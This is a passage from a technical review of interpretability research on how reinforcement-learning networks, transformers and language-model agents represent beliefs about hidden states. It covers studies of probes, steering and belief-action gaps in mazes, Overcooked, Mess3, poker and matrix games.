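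The 50-square maze has 51 positions and two possible goal sides, which makes 102 states. An agent that visits them equally often and always represents the current one correctly has $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits of information about the state. The best networks reached about 6.5. Only one of the 6.67 bits is for the goal's side, and the rest are for the agent's position, which it hardly needs for choosing its moves because it can walk right until it sees the junction.

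The network tracks position anyway because Q-learning trains it to estimate the value of each action. The treasure is worth 4 points, and each step of delay reduces its value by 2%. Walking right is therefore worth $4 \times 0.98^{50}$, or about 1.46 points, at the start, and 3.92 points one square before the junction. The best action is the same in both places, but the network has to output different values. Lambrechts and colleagues note more generally that estimating values requires a richer summary of the history than choosing the best action. Sharing 5 bits of information with the hidden state does not prove that a network remembers the cue, since position alone could supply them. In this maze the reward is better evidence, because an agent that forgot the cue would turn the wrong way half the time.

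The correlations also do not show that either quantity causes the other, because both increase with training and would be correlated anyway. The researchers did not alter the activations to test for a causal effect.

Another experiment added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent received noisy observations of these variables, so it could have tracked them. During training, the network's information about the useful part of the belief rose with reward, while its information about the irrelevant part fell. Both trends continued long after the agent was acting optimally. With four irrelevant variables, however, the network still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there is much more to know about four drifting variables.

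*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports that a recurrent network trained just to estimate future reward encoded belief information in its activations, but only when the network was large enough.

### A partner's skill as the unobserved state

In cooperative tasks, the unobserved state may be a fact about another agent. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents prepare and serve soup. Both earn the same reward for each soup they deliver.

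The partner's behaviour was fixed in advance, but its speed varied. It had to wait between actions, with one waiting time for preparing ingredients and another for serving. Each waiting time was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps during training, and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in the tests. The learning agent was a recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers. It was never given the partner's speeds. An extra action let it tell the partner which of the two jobs to do, so it was useful to know which one the partner did faster.

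The researchers compared this agent with three others:

- a network without memory;
- a recurrent network trained with only one partner;
- a recurrent network trained with many partners but unable to choose the partner's job.

The main agent produced more soup than the first two and more often gave the partner the job that the partner did faster. The researchers averaged each recurrent agent's activations from the start of an episode up to a given step, then trained linear probes on these averages to predict the partner's speeds. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy rose for all three recurrent agents as they gained experience with the partner. The increase was largest for the agent that could direct a variety of partners and smallest for the one that could not direct its partner.

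This fits the idea that an agent keeps information about a partner when that information affects its choices. Consistent with this, when the researchers made the learning agent faster, it needed its partner less and settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

However, the comparison between agents with and without control over their partner is confounded by a difference in the evidence they saw about its speeds. When an agent could not direct its partner, the experimenters switched the partner's job halfway through. In addition, the agent trained with one partner had no reason to learn how partners differ, yet a probe recovered more about those differences from its activations than from those of the agent without control. Some of what a probe finds may be a trace of recent inputs, as with the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues.

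The probe tests are also weaker evidence about new partners than the soup scores are. They used 46 pairs of speeds, but the test values allow only 25 pairs, so the agent had probably met some of these partners in training. The probes were tested on new episodes with the same partners they had been trained on. The results show that the agent's memory distinguishes those partners, but not that a single probe could read the speed of a partner outside its training data.

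In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an agent on 600-step episodes, half of which included a change of partner at an unpredictable time. In the tests, a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving was replaced at step 300 by one with the opposite strengths. Soup production fell and then recovered, and the agent shifted the partner's role from mostly preparing to mostly serving. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the episodes moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner to that of the second. The agent's memory therefore tracked the current partner rather than the original one.

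Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could sense only their own square and what they were holding, not their partner. These agents made 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.1 for one without memory. This evidence comes from the agents' behaviour, not their activations. For the agents that could see their partner, the link between the decoded speeds and the choice of job is only a correlation. The researchers suggest copying memories between agents, much as Wijmans and colleagues did, as a future test.

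### The Mess3 process

The networks described so far learned from reward or, in some of the earliest tasks, from predicting observations. Language models are first trained to predict the next token. To study what this training produces, researchers use hidden Markov processes, which resemble POMDPs without actions or rewards. An unseen state changes at random and produces a visible token at each step. A good predictor has to infer the state from the tokens.

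In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on a process called Mess3. Mess3 has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its present state with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each other token with probability 0.075.

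An observer who starts with no information gives each state a probability of one third. After A, the probabilities are (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a second A raises the first to about 0.97. If the second token is B instead, they become about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). B followed by A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the observer's belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as on how many of each appear.

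Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each of the three possible tokens moves all the points in the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of it near that token's corner. After the next token, each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

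Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every possible input and recorded the transformer's final-layer activations, a vector of 64 numbers for each token. They fitted a linear probe by ordinary regression to predict the belief from these activations. When plotted as points in the triangle, the probe's predictions closely reproduced the fractal.

With 64 numbers per input, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there. The researchers checked this in three ways. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, and it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. They repeated the analysis at several stages of training and saw the pattern emerge gradually as the errors fell. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the regression then put every point near the middle of the triangle, so the original match depended on which input produced which activations.

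These checks leave one alternative open. In the version of Mess3 above, if the belief in state 1 is $b_1$, the probability that the next token is A is

$$P(\text{A}) = 0.114 + 0.659\,b_1$$

The same formula holds for the other tokens and their states, so the next-token probabilities determine the belief. Because the network is trained to produce those probabilities, linear probing on Mess3 cannot show whether it represents a belief or only its own next-token prediction.

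### Beliefs that affect only later tokens

A second process, Random-Random-XOR, distinguishes tracking the hidden state from predicting only the next token. The first two tokens of every group of three are random bits, and the third is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose a predictor knows that a new group has just begun and sees its first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a predictor that discards the first bit can still predict the second equally well. But it then has to guess the third, which depends on both.

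This process gives rise to 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues decoded these beliefs from the transformer and measured the distances between them. The distances closely matched those between the correct beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but matched those between next-token predictions much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that did not affect its next output.

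The researchers could decode these beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers. When two beliefs lead to the same prediction, the last layer can lose the difference between them, so a researcher who had probed only that layer might have concluded that the network had no such beliefs.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far theory explains this result. A recurrent network has to store everything it will need for later predictions because it cannot reread earlier tokens, whereas a transformer can reread them and may recompute the belief when needed. Shai and colleagues accept that the theoretical argument is much less clear for transformers, and they mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) goes further and argues that ordinary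 next-token training isn't guaranteed to push a transformer to form beliefs. Training therefore tends to produce linear beliefs even though good prediction doesn't require them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that they arise as attention, the part of a transformer that looks back at earlier tokens, moves information within the space of beliefs.

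### From artificial tokens to language models

Later work added interventions and more realistic data. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when several independent processes produce the tokens together, transformers learn a separate belief about each process. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other. The two "agents" were simple random processes that each took the other's last output as input, and a transformer learned to predict the exchange.

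Separate beliefs about each agent can require far fewer numbers than a joint belief. If each agent has three internal states and one agent has three possible outputs, a joint belief needs $3 \times 3 \times 3 - 1 = 26$ numbers, while two separate beliefs need only 10. Linear probes decoded the beliefs about both agents from the transformer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, and the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. This intervention tests whether the beliefs affect the predictions, which the earlier correlations could not show, but the method did not work well on every process they tried.

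Natural text is a harder test. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered Google's Gemma 2 2B model while it wrote, always along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one, so it changed about every 20 tokens. The text looked ordinary, but the active direction slightly changed which words were likely. Because Jerpelea knew the transition rule and the steered model's word probabilities, he could calculate the exact belief about the active direction.

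Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters to predict this text. The best linear probe recovered the exact belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. Jerpelea also trained a network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. This network had not learned the ring, but it still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the ring-based text. Most of the decoded belief therefore came from recognising the style of recent words, and only a small part from knowing how the directions follow one another.

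In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models, with between about 2 and 9 billion parameters, instead of small purpose-built networks. They gave the models 20,000 letters (F, Q and V) generated by a hidden Markov process, with no explanation, so each model had to work out the process and track its state at the same time. Across 40 processes, the best linear probes had an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

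Some of this high score has a simpler explanation, because for most types of process, probes also did surprisingly well on activations from sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. Real sequences usually gave better results, though, especially where theory predicted a larger advantage. For processes whose beliefs go beyond the next-letter probabilities, the probes generally recovered more than those probabilities could explain. Replacing the decoded belief also shifted the model's predictions towards the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well, so the results may not hold for hidden Markov processes in general.

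They also found that the models' activations often contained more information than their outputs. For most combinations of model and process, a decoder trained on the activations predicted the next letter better than the model did. As in the poker study by Sobotka and colleagues, the comparison favors the decoder because it was trained on the correct probabilities.

### Prediction, reward and unused beliefs

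A network needs different information to predict observations than to earn reward. If the walls of a T-maze change colour in a pattern unrelated to the goal, a network trained to predict its next observation should track the pattern, but one trained only to find the goal can ignore it. The results on irrelevant variables from Lambrechts and colleagues and on missing detours from Wijmans and colleagues fit this account.

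Modern language models are trained first to predict text and then with rewards or examples of good answers. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens during the second stage to information that was needed in the first stage but is not rewarded in the second. They trained small transformers and recurrent networks to predict tokens from processes whose hidden state had two parts, then trained them further, rewarding answers that depended only on the first part. They measured how well a linear probe could recover the second part, how strongly it affected the network's decisions, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for, each relative to the original network.

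These three measures can change independently. After training on example answers, the transformer's information about the second part, insofar as it affected the next token, was still 98% as decodable as before, but the information's effect on decisions had fallen to 15% of its original level. A probe would have found an accurate belief that the network had largely stopped using for those decisions. In other cases, a probe could still read the information when its share of the variation had fallen to as little as a thousandth of the former level.

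Whether the network kept using the information depended largely on a common ingredient of reward training, a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the original model's probabilities, $q$ is the expected reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{q(h,a)/\beta}$$

When two answers have the same expected reward, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. If the original model was three times as likely to give one correct answer as another, the new model will be too, so it has to keep using any information that produced that ratio. Without the penalty, the networks could learn to give a single correct answer and stop using the rest of the belief. Li and colleagues note that most current training recipes leave the penalty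 out.

The networks rarely truly erased information. They did so when the researchers trained them for ten times as long with a strong pressure to shrink their weights, and they erased only information that was not needed for earning reward or making the next prediction. Recurrent networks lost more unneeded information than transformers did, because they use the same memory for decisions and for everything else. This may help explain why irrelevant information declined in the recurrent agents of Lambrechts and colleagues, which also had not been trained in prediction beforehand.

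*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared different ways of passing a calculated belief to a learning agent in eight tasks. Formats that preserved the belief accurately did not necessarily lead to good choices. Formats trained for a specific task often worked better, but they could do harm if they dropped the uncertainty an agent needs to decide when to gather more information, as in the tiger problem.

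### Objects that leave the camera's view

*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, October 2026) shows how much the choice of probe still matters. It tests FloWM, a learned simulator that predicts what a moving camera will see. Six coloured blocks slide around a room and bounce off its walls. The model receives the camera's view for 70 steps, then predicts the next 70 from the camera's movements alone. The hidden state is the position of each block outside the camera's view.

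FloWM stores the room as a grid of 33 by 33 cells, each with 256 numbers. It keeps five copies of the grid, one for blocks that stand still and one for each of four directions of movement, and shifts each copy at every step. The researchers tried to read the blocks' positions from this memory with two probes. One was a linear probe with 1,282 parameters per block colour, which judged each cell only by its own contents. The other was a neural network that could examine the whole grid and had about 7 million parameters per colour, compared with FloWM's 12.8 million in total.

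| Position of the block | Single-cell probe | Whole-grid probe |
|---|---|---|
| In view | 95.7% correct | 96.5% correct |
| Out of view | 66.1% correct | 88.6% correct |

Only the exact cell counted as correct, so random guessing would score below 0.1%. The two probes nearly agree on blocks in view, but the larger probe finds many blocks out of view that the smaller one misses. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the larger probe computes part of the answer itself. The information must be somewhere in the memory for any probe to find it, but for about a quarter of the larger probe's correct answers, it is not stored in a simple form in the block's own cell. The experiment does not show how much of the larger probe's advantage comes from seeing neighbouring cells and how much from having more parameters.

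The comparison between blocks in and out of view is complicated by the fact that the model receives no images during the prediction phase. A block "in view" is only one that the camera would have seen, yet the larger probe did 8 points better on these blocks. The researchers attribute the difference to how the model generates a predicted frame and writes it back into its memory. This adds no new evidence about the room, but it makes the model's prediction easier for the probe to read.

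The study compared FloWM with a conventional tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers and updates them with a Kalman filter, a standard form of Bayesian updating for noisy measurements. The tracker found 91% of the blocks that were out of view, but it received the positions of visible blocks from the simulator, with a little noise, while FloWM had to work from images. When the blocks moved diagonally, which none of FloWM's five grids represents, the tracker still found 93%. FloWM found 4%, and 11% after further training on diagonal movement. FloWM's memory of unseen objects therefore depended heavily on the kinds of movement its designers had built in. The study covers one simulated room and one released version of the model.

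### Networks without reports

Most of the networks in these experiments do not produce language. They output an action, a prediction of the next symbol or a video frame, none of which is a statement about the hidden state. If an Overcooked agent gives its partner the wrong job, it may have a poor estimate of the partner's speed or may be using a good estimate badly, and researchers cannot ask it which. These experiments can show that a network represents a belief, and sometimes that it uses one, but they cannot show a gap between what a network represents and what it reports.

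Balcells and colleagues gave the language models they studied only strings of letters, although the models could have answered a question. They found a difference between a model's activations and its prediction of the next letter, but did not test whether its activations differed from what it would say about the process.

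## Language-model agents in games and grid worlds

Because language models can both play a game and answer questions about it, researchers can compare decoded belief, stated belief and action in the same agent. Two studies from 2026 measured all three. Sobotka and colleagues used games that hide part of the situation from the agent, such as a poker game with an unknown card. Okcu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used a small grid world that the agent sees in full, so their study tests whether a model uses and reports a state it can see, not whether it infers an unobserved one.

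### Three games and five unknowns

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B. Besides poker, the models played repeated matrix games and The Chameleon.

In a matrix game, two players choose between actions A and B at the same time, and a table gives the points each earns for every combination. The model was given the table and a record of up to 30 earlier rounds, then chose its next action. Its opponent played A with a fixed probability, which the model had to estimate from the record. In some games there was no record, and the researchers looked instead for the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium can be worked out from the table with some algebra.

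The Chameleon is a party game for four. The players see a category, such as historical periods, and 16 possible secret words. Three players know the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to infer it from their clues. Each player says one related word as a clue, and then they vote on who they think the chameleon is. If the clues are "factory" and "steam", the chameleon might guess that the secret is "industrial revolution".

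For each unknown, the researchers compared an internal reading of the activations with the model's answer to a direct question.

| Unknown | Evidence the model has | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy in a matrix game | Earlier moves | Internal reading |
| Nash equilibrium | Table of points | Internal reading |
| Opponent's card in poker | Bets | Internal reading |
| Identity of the chameleon | Clue words | Internal reading |
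| Secret word | Clue words and the list of 16 | Direct question |

The opponent's strategy and the equilibrium are probability distributions, so the researchers scored estimates of them by their distance from the true distribution. With two actions, this distance is the difference between the estimated and true probabilities of action A. An estimate of 0.6 is off by 0.1 if the true probability is 0.7. For the other three unknowns, the researchers counted correct answers. Direct questioning was especially inaccurate for the equilibrium, where it did worse than even a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

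### Why the secret word is different

Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on labelled games for every unknown except the secret word. Each category has its own 16 words, so a probe with one output per word in one category would have no outputs for the words in another. For the secret word, they instead used an untrained reading of the activations and chose only which layer to read.

This difference probably explains much of the reversal. The question also suits a language model, because choosing the listed word that best fits "factory" and "steam" is close to ordinary text prediction. The model's own answer was better in this one case, where the internal reading had no labelled examples to learn from, so part of the report gap in the other four results may come from the probe's training.

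### A predictor that sees only the game record

A probe might succeed even if the model has inferred nothing about its opponent, because the activations contain traces of the opponent's moves that the probe could learn to add up. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw game record instead of on Llama's activations. Its inputs were the moves and points from every earlier round, the table of points and the round number. When the task was to identify which of two opponent types the model faced, the predictor also received descriptions of both.

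This predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is unsurprising because counting how often the opponent played A already gives a good estimate. A probe's success on this task is therefore weak evidence that the model has formed a belief. The predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did much better. Calculating either one requires multiplying or dividing inputs, which a linear predictor can't do, so Llama's layers must have done some of the computation. A harder test would compare the probe with a nonlinear predictor on the raw record, or with an untrained network like those that did surprisingly well in Mikulik and colleagues' experiments.

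The researchers also measured how easily a probe can learn the opponent's type from the activations. They calculated how many bits it takes to send the type in each game to a receiver who already has the activations and improves the probe as the types arrive. Without the activations, each type takes one bit. At the best layer, the activations shortened the message by a factor of 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for GPT-OSS. The type is therefore fairly easy to extract from the two larger models and much harder from the smallest.

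### The activations also predict the stated belief

In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues also trained probes on the same activations to predict what the model would say if asked. Excluding the equilibrium, where the model's answers were too poor to be informative, these probes were more accurate than the probes trained to predict the truth.

While the model chooses a move, its activations contain information about the answer it would give and information that could produce a better one. Each probe extracts the quantity researchers trained it to predict. A probe trained on the truth therefore shows what someone could learn from the activations, and it would be a mistake to treat its output as the model's one real opinion.

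The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests on base versions of Qwen3, which had not gone through that training, and in most cases the probes still outperformed the questions. The gap also remained when they changed the prompt, including when they presented the matrix game as a choice of business strategy by two chief executives.

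A more likely cause is that the models had no chance to reason before answering, because the prompts told them to give only an answer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in text first, were considerably more accurate in almost every task than models that answered at once. Developers do not provide access to these two models' activations, so this comparison shows that stated beliefs can improve but not whether the report gap closes.

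### Bayesian coherence

A belief should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt describes two types of opponent without identifying the one the model faces. Suppose that type 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.3. If $b_t$ is the belief after round $t$ and $\pi_i(a_t)$ is the probability that type $i$ makes the move seen in that round, Bayes' rule requires

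$$\log\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}$$

After an A, the right-hand side is $\log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98$. After a B, it is $\log(0.2/0.7) = -1.25$. An agent that starts at 0.50 and sees an A should move to about 0.73. If a probe's estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.72, the log-odds rise by 0.94, close to the correct 0.98. If the stated belief goes from 0.50 to 0.55, the log-odds rise by only 0.20.

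Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correlation between the actual and required changes across many games and called it the Bayesian coherence coefficient. It measures only how the belief changes, so the belief may still be wrong. An agent that gives type 1 a probability of 0.20 before seeing an A and 0.40 afterwards has made exactly the required change, even if the correct probability was 0.90 all along.

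Correlation also doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size. An agent that always moved its belief in the right direction, but by only a fifth of the required amount, would still have a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also report the slope of the line that best fits the changes. The slope is 1 for an agent that moves its belief by the right amount, and about 0.2 for one that always updates like the stated belief in the example.

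In poker and The Chameleon, the rules don't give the probability of each bet or clue, so the researchers obtained these probabilities from the opponent model. For every card the opponent might hold, they gave the opponent model that card with the same history and recorded how likely it was to make the bet it had actually made. The model under test was not given these probabilities, so it could score badly either because it combined the evidence poorly or because its estimate of how the opponent plays was wrong.

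In the early rounds, decoded beliefs were much more coherent than stated ones. Both then became less coherent, but the decoded beliefs declined more. The coefficient for decoded beliefs had fallen below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games, and after only three turns in poker and The Chameleon. In Llama's matrix games, the slope began near 1 and then declined, so the decoded belief increasingly underreacted to new moves.

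Llama may update poorly partly because it has unequal access to earlier moves. In round 15, probes could extract the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations more easily than the ones in between. Every round is equally good evidence about an opponent with a fixed strategy, so a model that relied mainly on the first and latest moves would update poorly.

The measure may cause part of the decline. In the example above, five As in a row should bring the belief in type 1 to 0.993, and a sixth should raise it to 0.997. That last step still adds 0.98 to the log-odds, so an error of half a percentage point in the probe could hide the entire update. An error that small would rarely affect the choice of action.

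The stated beliefs of three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also became less coherent over time, though more slowly in the two that reasoned first. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found independent evidence of weak updating in Llama 3.1 70B. They compared 1,084 beliefs the model stated during two-player poker with two calculated beliefs, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The stated beliefs were slightly closer to the card-only version, which suggests that the model gave too little weight to its opponent's actions.

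### Inferences with more steps

Sobotka and colleagues varied how much work it took to identify the opponent's type. In the one-step version, the prompt gives each type's probability of playing A.

In the two-step version, that probability also depends on whether the round is red or blue, so the model has to look up the colour before it can interpret the move. In one prompt, type 1 plays A with probability 0.82 in red rounds and 0.50 in blue ones, while type 2 does so with probability 0.05 in red rounds and 0.80 in blue ones. An A therefore favours type 1 by about 16 to 1 in a red round, but favours type 2 by 1.6 to 1 in a blue round.

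In the three-step version, the prompt gives only a table of points for each type. The model must work out the equilibrium strategy for each table and compare it with the opponent's moves. For one pair of tables in the paper, the opponent's equilibrium probability of playing A is about 0.51 for one type and 0.70 for the other.

The linear probe's accuracy fell below 0.65 in the two-step version, where guessing would give 0.5. In the three-step version it either fell further or stayed about the same, and was sometimes close to guessing. A probe with two hidden layers declined similarly, so the information had not simply moved into a form that a linear probe misses. Answers to the direct questions also became less accurate.

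The open models did worse with two steps than with one because they failed to combine the evidence without writing anything down. Weaker evidence doesn't explain the drop, since the commercial models that could reason in text did better with two steps, probably because the second colour gave them another chance to tell the types apart.

The models did not always play worse when the opponent's type was harder to decode. In a separate test that always included the tables of points, they chose the best action less often with two steps than with one. But with three steps, where the type was hardest to decode, Llama chose it 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. The researchers suggest that the models may have reacted directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying its type, or that the extra information in the easier versions misled them.

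The model may also have been able to choose well without knowing the test opponents' type. If those opponents played their equilibrium mix in a game like the printed one, the model would have earned the same number of points on average from A as from B.

### The points lost between belief and action

The belief-action gap is easiest to calculate in a matrix game, because the table lists the points for each outcome. Suppose a model earns 8 points for playing A against A, 2 for A against B, 4 for B against A and 6 for B against B. If its decoded belief gives a 0.7 probability that the opponent will play A, then the expected score is $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.2$ points for playing A and 4.6 for playing B. A model that plays A only 60% of the time has an expected score of 5.56, so its gap is $6.2 - 5.56 = 0.64$ points.

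Sobotka and colleagues found that acting optimally on the decoded belief would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. The activations in those games therefore contained enough information for a better decision. The calculation does not change the activations, so this conclusion holds whether or not the model uses the information that the probe found.

The 95% is a share of games, so it doesn't measure how many points the model lost. If the model in the example played A 99% of the time, the best response would still earn more, but only by 0.016 points. Some losses also have nothing to do with beliefs. The researchers drew the points in the table independently at random, and in half of all such two-action games, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In one of their printed examples, B earns more than A against either move, so a model that plays A has made a mistake that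 a better belief about its opponent could not have prevented.

Llama's bias toward the letter A accounts for some of the mistakes. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but usually gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. The bias toward A persisted when the prompt listed B first, so position was not the cause. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias and often changed the model's choice, but did not consistently earn it more points.

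GPT-5.4 mini came much closer to acting on its own stated beliefs. Best responses to those beliefs would have increased its expected payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games, so the gap between its stated beliefs and its actions returned when decisions were only slightly harder.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports a "knowing–doing" gap in poker, where models' moves departed from their written reasoning. An agent can also act on its stated belief and fail because the belief is wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports that, in a chess variant with a secretly movable royal piece, a Gemini model made 62 captures with high stated confidence, and only 1 took the right piece.

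### Steering the decoded belief

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded beliefs affect decisions by using the probe's weights as steering vectors. In poker, for example, they pushed the activations towards "the opponent has a high card". They counted an edit as successful if it brought the model's action probabilities closer to those in a matching game where the opponent did have a high card and played accordingly. If the model would bet 30% of the time normally and 10% in the matching game, steering it to 20% would be a success.

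The researchers counted any movement in the right direction as a success, so an edit with no useful effect should succeed about half the time. Steering succeeded in around 70% of trials in the matrix games, so the direction the probe found has some influence on the choice. This does not mean that steering changed the model's preferred action in most games. For GPT-OSS 20B in poker, steering succeeded about 50% of the time, which is no better than an edit with no useful effect.

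Models may use their beliefs despite the weak effect, because a direction that is good for reading a belief may not be the one later layers use to choose an action. The poker comparison was also demanding. An opponent with a high card is likely to bet differently, so the matching game may contain different visible evidence, and editing the activations does not change the bets in the prompt.

Sobotka and colleagues answer the first objection with their definition of the belief-action gap. They count it as a failure to turn belief into action, whatever the internal cause, when accurate information is available as the model chooses but the choice does not depend on it. This is a reasonable definition of lost performance, but it does not explain how the loss happens.

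In Llama, the opponent's type suddenly became easier to decode at around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict at around layers 35 to 40. The type was still decodable in the final layers, so the model had not lost the information by the time it chose. This order is consistent with the model inferring the type before choosing an action, but the correlation does not show that the inference produced the choice.

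### A grid world with nothing hidden

Okcu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 20B a task in which it did not have to infer the state of its environment. The model moved through a 9-by-9 grid of walls and open cells, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid, including the agent's position, and whether the agent had the key. The model then reasoned in text and chose left, right, up or down.

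The evidence therefore always determined the current state, so a correct belief would give that state a probability of 1. Any spread in the decoded belief comes from the probes or from how the model stores the information.

The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions from 200 runs through one layout. They trained separate probes for the agent's position, the key and the door, and combined the results into a probability for each of the 142 valid states. They did this at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning. They also made the model choose an action immediately, before any reasoning, for comparison.

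The probes became less accurate after reasoning. On states not in the training data, accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and from 100% to 88.6% for the door. The position probe predicted the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. It was within one cell 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after.

The last few reasoning tokens may mainly have contained information about the chosen move. The grid was still available in the prompt, so this result doesn't mean that the model lost access to its position after reasoning.

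### Splitting regret into two parts

A bad move can result from an uncertain belief or from poor use of that belief. To separate the two, Okcu and colleagues split an action's expected regret, $\Delta$, into two parts. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ mean the average under the decoded belief. Then $\Delta = R + I$, where

$$R = \max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]$$

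$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a')]$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap. $I$ is the value of perfect information, or how much an agent could gain by learning the true state before choosing.

The earlier T-maze agent believes "up" with probability 0.80 but turns down. The correct turn is worth 4.1 points more than the wrong one, so the agent's expected regret is $0.80 \times 4.1 = 3.28$. In the formula from Meng and colleagues, 2.46 of this is $R$ and the other 0.82 is $I$, the unavoidable loss.

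The grid has no table of points, so the researchers estimated the agent's values from its moves. They assumed that the agent usually moves towards states it values more, then fitted values that made its recorded choices likely, separately for before and after reasoning. The results table gives averages for all decisions, for decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, and for states absent from the probes' training data.

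| Decisions | Reasoning | $\Delta$ | $R$ | $I$ | Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | Before | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 | 1.494 |
| All 3,194 | After | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 | 2.085 |
| Every probe right, 2,465 | Before | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.163 | 1.106 |
| Every probe right, 2,465 | After | 0.554 | 0.288 | 0.266 | 1.811 |
| Unseen states, 762 | Before | 0.700 | 0.316 | 0.384 | 2.788 |
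| Unseen states, 762 | After | 0.670 | 0.199 | 0.472 | 3.020 |

In every group, the belief-action gap fell after reasoning while the decoded belief became more spread out. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can align actions with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

The size of the change is hard to interpret because the separate fits put the values before and after reasoning on different scales. Measuring the belief-action gap as a share of expected regret avoids this problem. That share fell from 69% before reasoning to 46% after across all decisions, and from 45% to 30% on unseen states.

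Even the ratio may exaggerate the improvement, because the gap can shrink just because the decoded belief spreads its probability more evenly across states. Suppose up is better than right by 2 points in one state, and right is better than up by 2 points in another. If an agent goes right and the decoded belief puts all its probability on the first state, the gap is 2. If the belief is split evenly between the two states, both actions have the same expected value, so the gap is zero even though the agent made the same move. The decoded beliefs in this experiment did become more spread out, even where every probe's top prediction was correct.

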